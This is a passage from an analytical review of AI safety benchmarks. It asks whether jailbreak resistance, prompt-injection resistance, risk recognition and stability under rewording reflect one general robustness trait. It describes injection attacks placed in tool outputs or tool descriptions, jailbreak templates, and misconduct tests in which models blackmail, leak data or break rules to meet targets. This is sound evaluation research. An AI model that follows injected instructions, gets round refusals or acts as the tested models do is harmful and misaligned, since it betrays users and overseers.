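Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran these benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine developers, using the official code and scorers. All the models came out in 2024 or 2025. Only five have AgentDojo results, too few to tell whether the two injection tests agree, but 18 have valid results on the other three benchmarks. Here are three of the 18:

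| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

Higher scores are safer in every column. Specificity is the share of safe records that the model labels safe. The InjecAgent score is the share of valid replies in which the attack failed, and the AgentHarm score is 1 minus the average credit earned on harmful tasks. Each of these models scored best of the 18 on one test. Llama 3.1 8B, the best on AgentHarm, is last on R-Judge specificity and second to last on InjecAgent.

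The choice of questions probably doesn't explain the disagreement. When Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items into random halves, results on the two halves agreed closely, with estimated reliabilities of at least 0.96 for all three scores. They ran each model only once, though, so they couldn't measure variation between runs.

AgentHarm and InjecAgent may disagree partly because they score failed attempts differently. A model gets a safer score on AgentHarm when it tries a harmful task and fails, while InjecAgent leaves invalid replies out of the score, so the two tests would tend to disagree about weak models. Only 116 of Llama 3.1 8B's 300 replies on InjecAgent were valid. Counting the invalid ones as safe would raise its score from 0.32 to 0.74, and counting them as successful attacks would lower it to 0.12. A model that produces so many invalid replies may also owe part of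 its AgentHarm score to failing at the harmful tasks.

Scores on InjecAgent and AgentHarm correlate at −0.33 across 19 models, so models that resist planted instructions tend, if anything, to complete more of the harmful tasks that users give them. But the correlation is weak, and it shrinks to −0.22 when the one model without R-Judge results is left out. R-Judge specificity correlates at 0.30 with InjecAgent and at 0.02 with AgentHarm.

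These results are hard to reconcile with one strong general factor, but they are compatible with a weaker one. Even if the 18 models were independent, an observed correlation of 0.02 would be compatible with a true correlation from about −0.45 to 0.48. That range excludes the 0.64 that a single general factor produced in the first section's example, but includes the 0.31 produced by a general factor above separate kinds of robustness. The models are not independent, though, and leaving out one developer at a time gives estimates from −0.22 to 0.39.

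### The trade-off that vanished

The correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm was 0.02 across 18 models. Wang and colleagues had earlier seen a correlation of −0.64 in a set of seven models, which looked like a trade-off in which models that do less harm as agents also raise more false alarms about harmless records. Such a trade-off would have resembled the strictness factor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found in chat benchmarks.

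Seven models are too few to give a reliable correlation. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. With seven models, two unrelated tests would give a correlation as strong as 0.64 in either direction about one time in seven. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU scores, a measure of capability, similarly fell from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among 20.

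### A good score for calling everything unsafe

The figures above use specificity, but R-Judge's official ranking uses F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of records labelled unsafe that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a model answers "unsafe" every time without reading the record. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is π, the share of all records that are unsafe. Its score is therefore

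F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In the current release of R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so labeling every record unsafe would give an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results score lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five can distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Llama 3.1 8B comes close to always answering "unsafe", since it labels 96% of the safe records unsafe. Its F1 works out at about 0.70. o3-mini recognises 97% of the safe records but misses nearly half of the unsafe ones, so its F1 is 0.702. The model with the most false alarms and the model with the fewest therefore get almost the same official score. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe records that a model labels correctly, separates them much better. Llama 3.1 8B gets 0.52 and o3-mini gets 0.76, while always answering "unsafe" would get 0.5.

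Yuan and colleagues compared their original 11 models with random guessing, which scored an F1 of 0.51. Only GPT-4o, at 0.74, would have beaten a model that always answered "unsafe".

The choice of metric also affects whether R-Judge looks like a capability test. Its correlation with MMLU is 0.76 for F1, 0.71 for balanced accuracy and only 0.16 for specificity. A factor analysis could therefore group R-Judge with the knowledge tests or separate it from them, depending on which score the researcher used.

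### What remains after adjusting for capability

Wang and colleagues also compared the safety scores with three outside measures. One is the success rate on 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a test of ordinary agent work. Another is how often a model avoids blackmail or leaking information in fictional scenarios. The last is resistance to jailbreaks, measured with 50 harmful StrongReject prompts in each of three jailbreak templates. (With only one template, half of the models refused everything, so the test couldn't rank them.)

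They tested every model on MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, under the same conditions. They averaged the standardised scores to measure capability. The first row of the table shows how capability correlates with the outside measures. The other rows show partial correlations, adjusted for capability.

| Score | Task success | Avoiding misconduct | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
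| Capability (unadjusted) | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

The partial correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance is the only strong one. Resampling whole developers gives a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97, so the link is probably real, but its strength is very uncertain. It suggests that the tendency to decline harmful requests carries over from chat to tool use. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that many models complied with openly malicious agent tasks even without a jailbreak. This is compatible with the correlation, because models can become less safe when they get tools and still rank in much the same order.

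Incompetence, blanket refusal and shared graders don't explain the correlation well. Replacing AgentHarm's score with the rate of outright refusal lowers the correlation only to 0.67, and it should fall much further if AgentHarm mainly rewarded incompetence. AgentHarm scores are also almost uncorrelated with answering the harmless prompts in XSTest (a partial correlation of 0.01 among 17 models), which wouldn't be the case if the link came from models that refuse everything. Both tests use OpenAI models as graders, but AgentHarm relies mostly on fixed rules, and regrading the jailbreak replies with a Gemini model produced almost the same ranking.

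The 0.72 correlation is good evidence for a fairly narrow trait, since both tests measure whether a model declines to do harm at a user's request. With a general safety trait, jailbreak resistance should also correlate with ignoring planted instructions (InjecAgent) and recognising risks, but those correlations are 0.21 and about −0.1 to −0.2. Still, the contrast is less certain than it looks. The interval for InjecAgent and jailbreak resistance runs from −0.36 to 0.67, so a substantial correlation is possible. Two models also lack AgentHarm results, and their scores could lower the 0.72 to as little as 0.46, with an interval that includes zero.

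The links to misconduct vary with the metric and the set of models. R-Judge's partial correlation is 0.37 when R-Judge is scored by specificity, 0.04 when it is scored by balanced accuracy, and −0.46 when it is scored by recall among the 18 shared models. Capability's correlation with avoiding misconduct weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when the set grew from 21 models to 40. None of the safety scores clearly predicts task success once capability is held fixed, but the intervals are wide (−0.79 to 0.23 for AgentHarm and −0.28 to 0.62 for InjecAgent).

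With 18 models, the study had only about a 35% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4. The true correlation would have to be about 0.62 for that chance to reach 80%. Where the study found no correlation, the result is therefore evidence against a strong connection between the behaviours, but very little evidence against a moderate one.

Developers' choices may matter more than capability for some of these behaviours. In the expanded set, after adjusting for capability, differences between developers accounted for about 57% of the variation in jailbreak resistance and 34% in avoiding misconduct. The 0.72 could partly reflect how much effort each developer puts into training models to refuse.

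### The same injected text in two places

Even resistance to injected instructions may not be a single trait. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) attacked 13 models in AgentDojo's environments, placing identical text either in a tool's output or in its description, which the model reads before deciding which tool to use.

GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's task 55% of the time when the text was in the output and 7% of the time when it was in the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so 9% of the time when the text was in the output and 75% of the time when it was in the description. Moving the text reversed the order of 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models (45%). Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so a model's relative resistance in one place barely predicts its relative resistance in the other.

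Random variation is unlikely to be the main reason. For each model, Sakib and colleagues used the more vulnerable place in three of the four environments to predict the more vulnerable place in the fourth, and they were right 77% of the time. Models may differ in how much authority they give to tool descriptions, which normally come from whoever set up the agent. But the study used essentially one kind of attack text, and other wordings might produce a different pattern.

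### Low agreement among newer models

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on four benchmarks. These were AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets. The researchers measured how closely the benchmarks agreed in ranking the models using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four random rankings. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), and they concluded that the rankings were essentially unrelated.

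This result is weaker evidence for separate traits than it seems. InjecAgent could hardly rank the models, because no attack succeeded against ten of the 11 with complete results.

The AgentDojo scores may also be inverted. Li and colleagues report that attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 100% of the time, which they attribute to highly capable agents following every instruction, including injected ones. Yet the same three models resisted every attack on InjecAgent, and Sakib and colleagues recorded no successes in 403 attempts to hijack GPT-5.4 through tool outputs. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as 1 minus AgentDojo's "security" score, but in the original benchmark the security function checks whether the attacker's goal was met, so a high value means that the attack worked. Li and colleagues appear to have used Inspect Evals' version of *AgentDojo*,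 whose documentation is ambiguous because it defines security as avoiding the attacker's goal but then equates it with the attack success rate.

W depends heavily on the direction of the AgentDojo scores. If tied models share their average rank, W is about 0.19 with the scores as published and about 0.56 with the AgentDojo column reversed. Much of the increase comes from Grok 4.20, which would then be the least safe of the 11 models on all four tests. Without it, chance could easily explain the remaining agreement. The reversal also may not be correct, since it would make Llama 4 Maverick one of the safer models on AgentDojo, although 42% of InjecAgent's attacks on it succeeded. Until someone checks the direction of the scores, the W of 0.10 is weak evidence.

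Li and colleagues also catalogued 40 agent-safety benchmarks by the risks they cover. Five mainly test resistance to injected instructions, but none mainly tests robustness as the researchers define it, and only seven cover it at all. Their definition covers acting on hallucinated information, letting one mistake cause others, and behaving inconsistently when the same situation is described differently. They recommend that new benchmarks include at least five paraphrases of every test case.

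## Whether stability under rewording is a trait of the model

Researchers measure stability under rewording by changing the wording, spelling or layout of a benchmark question without changing its meaning, then comparing a model's answers. One test in HELM (2022) scored each model by its worst result across a question and several altered copies.

Stability on these tests may be a trait of the model or a by-product of finding a task easy. If it is a trait, a model that copes with typos in a science exam should also cope with them in a reading test, and perhaps with paraphrases as well. If it is a by-product, a model would be stable on the tasks it has mastered and unstable on the rest, and a general robustness factor would measure only accuracy.

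### Three measures of stability

Suppose three models answer ten questions, first as written and then reworded. Model A misses the same two questions both times and gives the same wrong answers. Model B misses two questions the first time and a different two the second time. Model C misses the same eight questions both times and gives the same wrong answers.

| Model | Loss of accuracy | Same answer both times | Right both times |
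|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| B | 0 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| C | 0 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The models all lose the same amount of accuracy. Consistency, in the next column, is lower for B than for A and C, which are equal. In the last column, which gives the worst case over the two versions, C ranks last, mainly because it is bad at the task. So whether stability appears to follow accuracy depends partly on the measure.

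Model B is plausible. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) tested four models and found that one phrasing is rarely the best or the worst for every question. The interaction between phrasing and question accounted for 54% of the variability in results on single questions. A new phrasing therefore tends to help with some questions and hurt with others, so average accuracy may barely change.

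### How much rewording costs

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered eight popular benchmarks and tested two commercial models and six open-weight ones. They made four kinds of change: word-level changes, such as typos and split words; padding, which puts characters such as quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt; augmentation, which adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase; and paraphrases written by GPT-4o. An LLM judge checked samples of the altered questions and found that 99.8% still had all the crucial information.

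The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost to the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
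| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure makes the rankings look less stable than they are, because it counts even one swap between two closely matched models. With no worked examples in the prompt, the rankings before and after correlated at 0.87 to 0.91 for splitting words or putting spaces around punctuation, but only at 0.63 to 0.67 for padding with quotation marks or blank lines.

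Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in each model's right and wrong answers into two parts. One part comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and the other from the model getting the same question right in one version and wrong in another. The second part was roughly half the total for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial models. These shares are upper limits, because each model answered each version only once, and some answers might have changed even if the prompt hadn't.

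Some apparent instability comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. For four open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, they first used the conventional method, which takes the option each model gave the highest probability as its answer. The models' rankings under different templates correlated at only 0.30 on average. When an LLM judge scored the models' written answers instead, the correlation rose to 0.92, and the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005.

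Rule-based scoring can work as well if the rules are good. On MATH, where the scoring program recognises equivalent expressions, the rankings correlated at 0.96 whichever method was used. But a crude scoring rule adds method variance, so a "stability" factor based on such scores could partly reflect how reliably models follow an answer format. Brittlebench may have this problem too, since it asks models to reply with the letter of an option.

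Better scoring doesn't remove all the instability. Human annotators checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The model got only 52% of the questions either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12.

### Stability as a by-product of an easy task

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that stability emerges once a model has mastered a task. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets, which ranged from IMDB (judging the sentiment of film reviews) to GPQA. Each model answered each question 24 times, once for every combination of two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three noise conditions and two temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words). A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 answers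 were the same. Across the 54 model-dataset pairs, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

However, that figure mostly reflects how the datasets differ. The nine models averaged 97% on IMDB and 45% on GPQA, and differences between datasets account for about 87% of the variance in accuracy across the 54 pairs. The close fit therefore shows that models are more stable on easy datasets. A robustness factor concerns differences in stability between models on the same test, and accuracy can predict little of those differences even when the fit over pooled datasets is excellent.

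Two of the nine models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, are within a point of each other in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. On MMLU, their accuracy differs by six points and their consistency by 40. On the fitted line, consistency rises by about one point for every point of accuracy, so something about the models besides accuracy must matter a lot here.

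Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also compared the models with a chance baseline. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would get all 24 versions right on only 48% of questions (0.97²⁴). Actual consistency on IMDB was between 81% and 94%. They take this to suggest that the link between performance and stability isn't trivial. But any model will beat this baseline if some questions are harder for it than others. A model that always misjudged the same three reviews out of 100 would be perfectly consistent without needing any skill beyond judging the other 97 correctly.

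Their other source of evidence is ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, which allows comparison between models because it gives accuracy and robustness scores for 14 models on each dataset. On WikiTableQuestions, where most of the models score between 80% and 92%, accuracy and robustness correlate at 0.98. This strongly supports the by-product view, though part of the correlation is arithmetic, because a model that is nearly always right has little room to vary.

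On FinQA, a set of financial questions on which no model exceeds 47%, the correlation is −0.11. It rises to 0.61 without Llama 3.1 8B, which has the lowest accuracy (4%) and the highest robustness score (0.63). ToRR calculates robustness from how much a model's score on a question varies between versions, so a model that is always wrong can still get a high robustness score.

If stability came from general competence, larger models should also be more stable, but the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that prompt sensitivity falls as models within a series get larger. But Sadrieh cites earlier work on Llama 2 chat models in which the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.156 for the 70-billion-parameter model, even though average performance improved.

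### Does a stable model stay stable elsewhere?

If stability is a trait, models that are stable on one dataset should tend to be stable on others. In the ToRR scores for 14 models, robustness on WikiTableQuestions correlates with robustness on FinQA at 0.31, while accuracy on the two datasets correlates at 0.69. So accuracy carries over between these datasets better than stability does. With only 14 models, though, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one.

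If stability is a trait of the model, it should also carry over from one kind of change to another. In the Brittlebench results, GPT-5 lost the least of the eight models to padding and the most to paraphrasing, while Llama 3.1 8B lost the most to padding and nothing to paraphrasing. The six rank correlations between the four kinds of change range from −0.48 to 0.38 and average 0.02.

The paraphrasing results are weak evidence because seven of the eight models lost about a point or less, so their order could easily be noise. Leaving them out raises the average to 0.22. Eight models from four developers are too few to rule out a moderate common factor, but these figures don't support a strong one, even among changes as similar as typos and stray quotation marks.

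In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompt robustness is a trait of the model. They gave models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) three factual datasets and three that ask for opinions or values, and changed the prompts in seven ways. They measured consistency as the share of a question's versions in which a model gives its most common answer. Consistency averaged 0.85 on the factual datasets and 0.79 on the opinion datasets. Depending on the kind of change, it ranged from 0.94 when they replaced words with near-synonyms to 0.41 when they reordered the answer options.

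The effect of each kind of change differed between models (χ² = 617 with 18 degrees of freedom), and Kamal and colleagues concluded that robustness "is not a single model trait". They recommend reporting it separately for each combination of model, dataset and kind of change. The advice is sensible, but this interaction between model and kind of change is weaker evidence against a single trait than it seems. The model also had a clear overall effect (χ² = 173 with 3 degrees of freedom), which was larger per degree of freedom.

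An interaction can also occur without changing the models' order. Suppose one model's consistency is 0.95 under synonyms and 0.60 under reordering, and another's is 0.93 and 0.35. The gap grows from 0.02 to 0.25, so there is an interaction, but the first model is more stable under both changes. Something similar seems to have happened with Qwen, which Kamal and colleagues describe as more robust overall. A test for a trait should measure how often the models' order reverses, and four model families are too few to estimate that.

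Consistency under reordered options is also suspiciously low, at 0.485 on the factual datasets. A model's most common answer is at least as common as the right answer, so average consistency can't be lower than average accuracy. The models would therefore have to get fewer than half of these questions right, yet four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters score between 83% and 90% on ARC-Challenge in Hua and colleagues' tests. Kamal and colleagues mention converting substituted labels back to the original letters when they standardised the answers, but they don't mention doing the same for reordered options. If they compared letters, a model that correctly followed an answer from position A to position C would count as inconsistent. Since reordering had by far the largest effect, this could account for a good part of the interactions.

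Some evidence from agents, however, suggests that robustness may be a trait of the model. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on customer-service tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of research tasks that require web browsing and other tools. They reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and changed the format of the data that tools returned. On GAIA, robustness did not vary systematically with task difficulty. Models that coped well with these disturbances on easy tasks tended to do so on hard ones too, and the researchers suggest that robustness may depend more on a model's architecture or training than on its reasoning about a particular task.

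This is weaker evidence for a trait than it looks, because it comes mainly from tool failures and format changes, where nearly all the models scored close to the maximum. Rewording separated the models much better, and its effect depended on the task. Most of the leading models coped with casual rephrasing on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench allows only a narrow set of valid actions, so a slight misreading does little damage, whereas on GAIA it can lead an agent to pursue an entirely different search.

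Neither view fits all of these results. Datasets differ enough that a model's robustness score on one is a poor guide to its score on another, as the by-product view predicts. But models with nearly equal accuracy on the same questions can differ greatly in stability, which that view doesn't explain.

### Why losses are poor material for factor analysis

A model's loss of accuracy under a change is an unreliable measure because it is the difference between two scores that mostly measure the same thing. This weakens the natural way to settle the question, a factor analysis of models' losses under many kinds of change.

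Suppose a model's original and reworded scores each have a reliability of 0.9 and correlate at 0.85. If both have variance 1, their difference has variance 2 × (1 − 0.85) = 0.30. Each score has an error variance of 0.1, and if the errors are independent, they add up to 0.20 in the difference. Only 0.10 of the 0.30 then reflects real differences between models. In general, for two scores with equal variance and equal reliability,

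reliability of the difference = (reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation).

Here that is (0.9 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85) = 0.33. Two very good tests have produced a poor one, because subtraction removes most of what they measure in common and keeps the error from both. (Using the same questions in both versions helps, since some of the error is then shared and cancels out.)

Unreliable measurements of losses can hide a real trait, just as a saturated test can. If the true losses from typos and from paraphrases correlated at 0.8, and we measured each with a reliability of 0.33, the observed correlation would be only about 0.27.

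Losses can also make it look as if there is a general trait when there isn't one. Researchers usually subtract every altered score from the same original score, so if a model does unusually well on the original questions by chance, all its losses go up together. In the example, this shared error has a variance of 0.1 and each loss has a variance of 0.30, so two losses with nothing else in common would still correlate at 0.33. A factor analysis of ten such losses would find a sizable general factor that reflected only chance error in the original score. Measuring the original accuracy separately for each loss, on different questions, would avoid this.

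Even a reliable loss can measure the wrong thing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, trained small language models to write variants of questions from HellaSwag, the common-sense test, and tried the results on 12 models. Only one of their seven kinds of variant is a plain rewording. The others change the task, for instance by asking for the least plausible ending to a story instead of the most plausible one. Three Llama models show the pattern:

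| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy on variants | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.7% | 31.8% | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.7% | 34.1% | 30.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.5% | 35.7% | 35.9 |

Among the 11 open-weight models, the largest does best on the variants and also has the largest loss. The loss correlates with original accuracy at 0.98 because the variants were so hard that accuracy on them hardly differs between these models. The loss is therefore almost the original score minus a constant. GPT-4o, the only proprietary model, did far better on the variants, with 65.7%. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness lags behind capability. That is fair, but in a factor analysis the open-weight models' losses would act as a capability test with the sign reversed. Plain rewording contributed the least to the loss.

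A test can also be so easy that every model keeps nearly all of its accuracy, a ceiling effect seen with XSTest. The tool failures in Rabanser and colleagues' study are another example. Their software makes 20% of tool calls fail, but in the published pseudocode it retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. An agent would see a failure in only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so it isn't surprising that most models coped.

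Their scoring adds to the problem. They divide accuracy under disturbance by original accuracy and count any ratio above 1 as 1, so a model that improves by ten points gets the same score as one that doesn't change. Capping the ratio makes sense for measuring reliability, but it discards variation that a factor analysis would need.

Consistency scores avoid the subtraction, but they still depend on accuracy. A model that gets 95% of questions right in each of two versions must get at least 90% right both times, while a model that gets 50% right in each could get none right both times. To compare models' stability fairly, researchers would need to match them on accuracy or, better, use question-level data to estimate how much each kind of change shifts each model's chance of a right answer.

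### Rewording and attacks on the same models

The most important correlation for a general robustness factor is between stability under rewording and resistance to attacks. No published study appears to correlate models' stability under harmless rewording with their resistance to jailbreaks or injected instructions. Rabanser and colleagues left adversarial attacks out of their study. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues leave adversarial robustness to future work and warn that their conclusions may not extend to it.

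The closest thing to a test of this is the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which restyles harmful requests and shared a factor with HarmBench. But its score is a refusal rate, so a strict model will do well on both tests even if rewording changes its answers as often as any other model's.

If stability under rewording is a by-product of competence, it should have little positive correlation with jailbreak resistance, because jailbreak resistance didn't rise with capability in Ren and colleagues' data. If stability is part of a general robustness trait, the correlation should be clearly positive among models of equal capability.

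With perfectly reliable scores, a study would need about 47 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4 between stability under rewording and resistance to jailbreaks. If stability were measured by a loss with a reliability of 0.33, and the jailbreak test had a reliability of 0.9, the expected correlation would shrink to 0.22 and the study would need about 160 models. Averaging the losses over many benchmarks would reduce the number of models needed.

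Another option is to paraphrase the harmful requests themselves and count how often a model switches between refusing and complying. This would measure stability in the behaviour that matters for safety, but it would have a problem similar to the one with accuracy, because a model that refuses 99% of requests has almost no opportunity to switch.

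## What happens to other kinds of robustness when one is changed

Nearly all the evidence so far compares different models, so two scores could correlate because of something else the developers did. An experiment compares a model with an altered copy of itself, so the developer, the size and most of the training stay the same.

If a general factor causes the scores in the first section's example, training that raises the factor by one standard deviation should raise each score by its loading: 0.9 and 0.8 standard deviations for the two jailbreak tests, 0.6 for the injection test and 0.5 for the typo test. If the scores correlate only because careful developers train for everything, training against jailbreaks needn't change the injection and typo scores. Training usually also teaches something specific to the task, so the trained score should rise most under either explanation, and only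 the untrained scores help distinguish between them.

Early results gave little sign that one kind of robustness carries over to another. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) describes an image-recognition study by Taori and colleagues (2020), which found that robustness to artificial changes gave little or no robustness to natural shifts in the data. The survey also cites studies in which language models failed on new kinds of attack, but it says that researchers had hardly explored transfer between artificial and natural changes in language. The models in these studies were much weaker than today's.

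### Training for one kind and measuring others

The broadest transfer comes from OpenAI, where Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained GPT-5 Mini to follow an instruction hierarchy. In this hierarchy, the system message outranks the developer's message, which outranks the user's, which outranks text that a tool returns. In a typical exercise, the system message forbids revealing a PIN, another language model writes a lower-ranking message designed to extract it, and a short program checks the reply. Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of the training because a program can't grade them objectively. They then tested the model on other tasks:

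| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring injected instructions (internal test) | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2 (injections and other instruction conflicts) | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Conflicts between system and user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Answering when a similar-looking request is allowed (TensorTrust) | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
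| Preferred to OpenAI's o1 in chat | 0.71 | 0.66 |

When the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe behaviour also fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. So training on simple conflicts improved both resistance to injections and refusal of harmful requests, while science scores hardly changed. This is good evidence that the two kinds of robustness can share a cause.

The cause may be fairly narrow, though. Ignoring an injected instruction and refusing a request that the system message forbids both depend on giving authority to the right source, which is what the training taught. Guo and colleagues suggest that safety improved because harmful requests conflict with the policy. A model that had learned only to respect the system message would show the same gains without handling typos any better.

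The training could also have taught the model to refuse more, so the exercises included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these requests out, average robustness was slightly higher (0.957 instead of 0.941), so an experiment that measured only robustness would have favoured the model trained without them. But that model scored lower on avoiding over-refusal (0.831 instead of 0.950) and on helpfulness (0.613 instead of 0.773).

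Kumar and Mishra suggest that making a model less sensitive to the wording of prompts also makes it less vulnerable to attacks. Consistency training applies a version of this idea. The model first answers a plain prompt, and then learns to respond in the same way when the prompt contains an irrelevant cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used it against sycophancy, where the cue is a user's preference for a wrong answer, and against jailbreaks, where the cue is the text wrapped around a harmful request. One version trains the model to produce the same output, and the other trains it to have the same internal activations. Here are the results of the jailbreak training for two of their five models, in percent:

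| Model and training | ClearHarm jailbreaks that worked | WildGuardTest jailbreaks that worked | XSTest harmless prompts answered | WildJailbreak harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Same outputs | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Same activations | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, untrained | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
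| Same outputs | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| Same activations | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |

Training Gemma to match outputs cut successful ClearHarm jailbreaks from 76% to 11% without changing the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered. Jailbreak resistance can therefore improve without making a model refuse many more harmless prompts. The same training made Gemini answer fewer harmless prompts as its jailbreak resistance improved, which is roughly what would happen if training only made a model refuse more. The tests included both new jailbreaks and ones like those in training. The harmless sets contain only 86 and 105 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

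In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) changed consistency training so that the model learns from its own current replies instead of a fixed set. They then trained a separate attacker against each defended model. These attackers succeeded on 97% of new harmful requests against the undefended models and on almost none against the models with the new training.

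The older method protected gpt-oss-20b about as well, but the model's accuracy fell to single digits on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following. So a model's jailbreak resistance can rise while its capability collapses. This is fairly weak evidence that the two are separate, because a model that can hardly answer anything is also of little use to an attacker.

Both groups reduced sycophancy and jailbreaks with one method, but this doesn't show that the two problems share an underlying weakness, because a method can work on two unrelated problems. Both groups trained a separate copy of the model for each problem, and neither reports trying the jailbreaks on the copy trained against sycophancy, which would have tested whether the weakness is shared. None of these three studies reports how the training affected ordinary questions with typos or paraphrases.

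### Chance differences between training runs

Training is partly random, so some changes seen in a single model may not recur if the training is repeated. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this randomness in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took small models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset, and safety-trained two copies of each on the same examples in different orders, which produced 150 models. They then gave each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often it failed to refuse.

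The choice of pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models failed, differences between pretraining runs on the same data for 32%, and the order of the later training examples for the remaining 19%. By these figures, the failure rates of two models that differ only in the order of those examples will typically be √(2 × 0.19), or about 0.6, standard deviations apart, so a modest gain after one training run could be luck. The drop from 68% to 3% for Gemini is far too large to be luck, but the smaller side effects on over-refusal and capability may be.

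Failure rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, at 0.811 between runs on the same data, and at 0.779 between runs on different data. Much of this agreement arises because some jailbreaks are stronger than others. The rest comes mostly from sharing a pretraining run, and hardly at all from sharing data. A factor estimated across models can capture how often they fail, but most of the weaknesses specific to a run will be counted as noise. All the models had a billion parameters or fewer, so the proportions may differ in larger ones.

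### One direction or several

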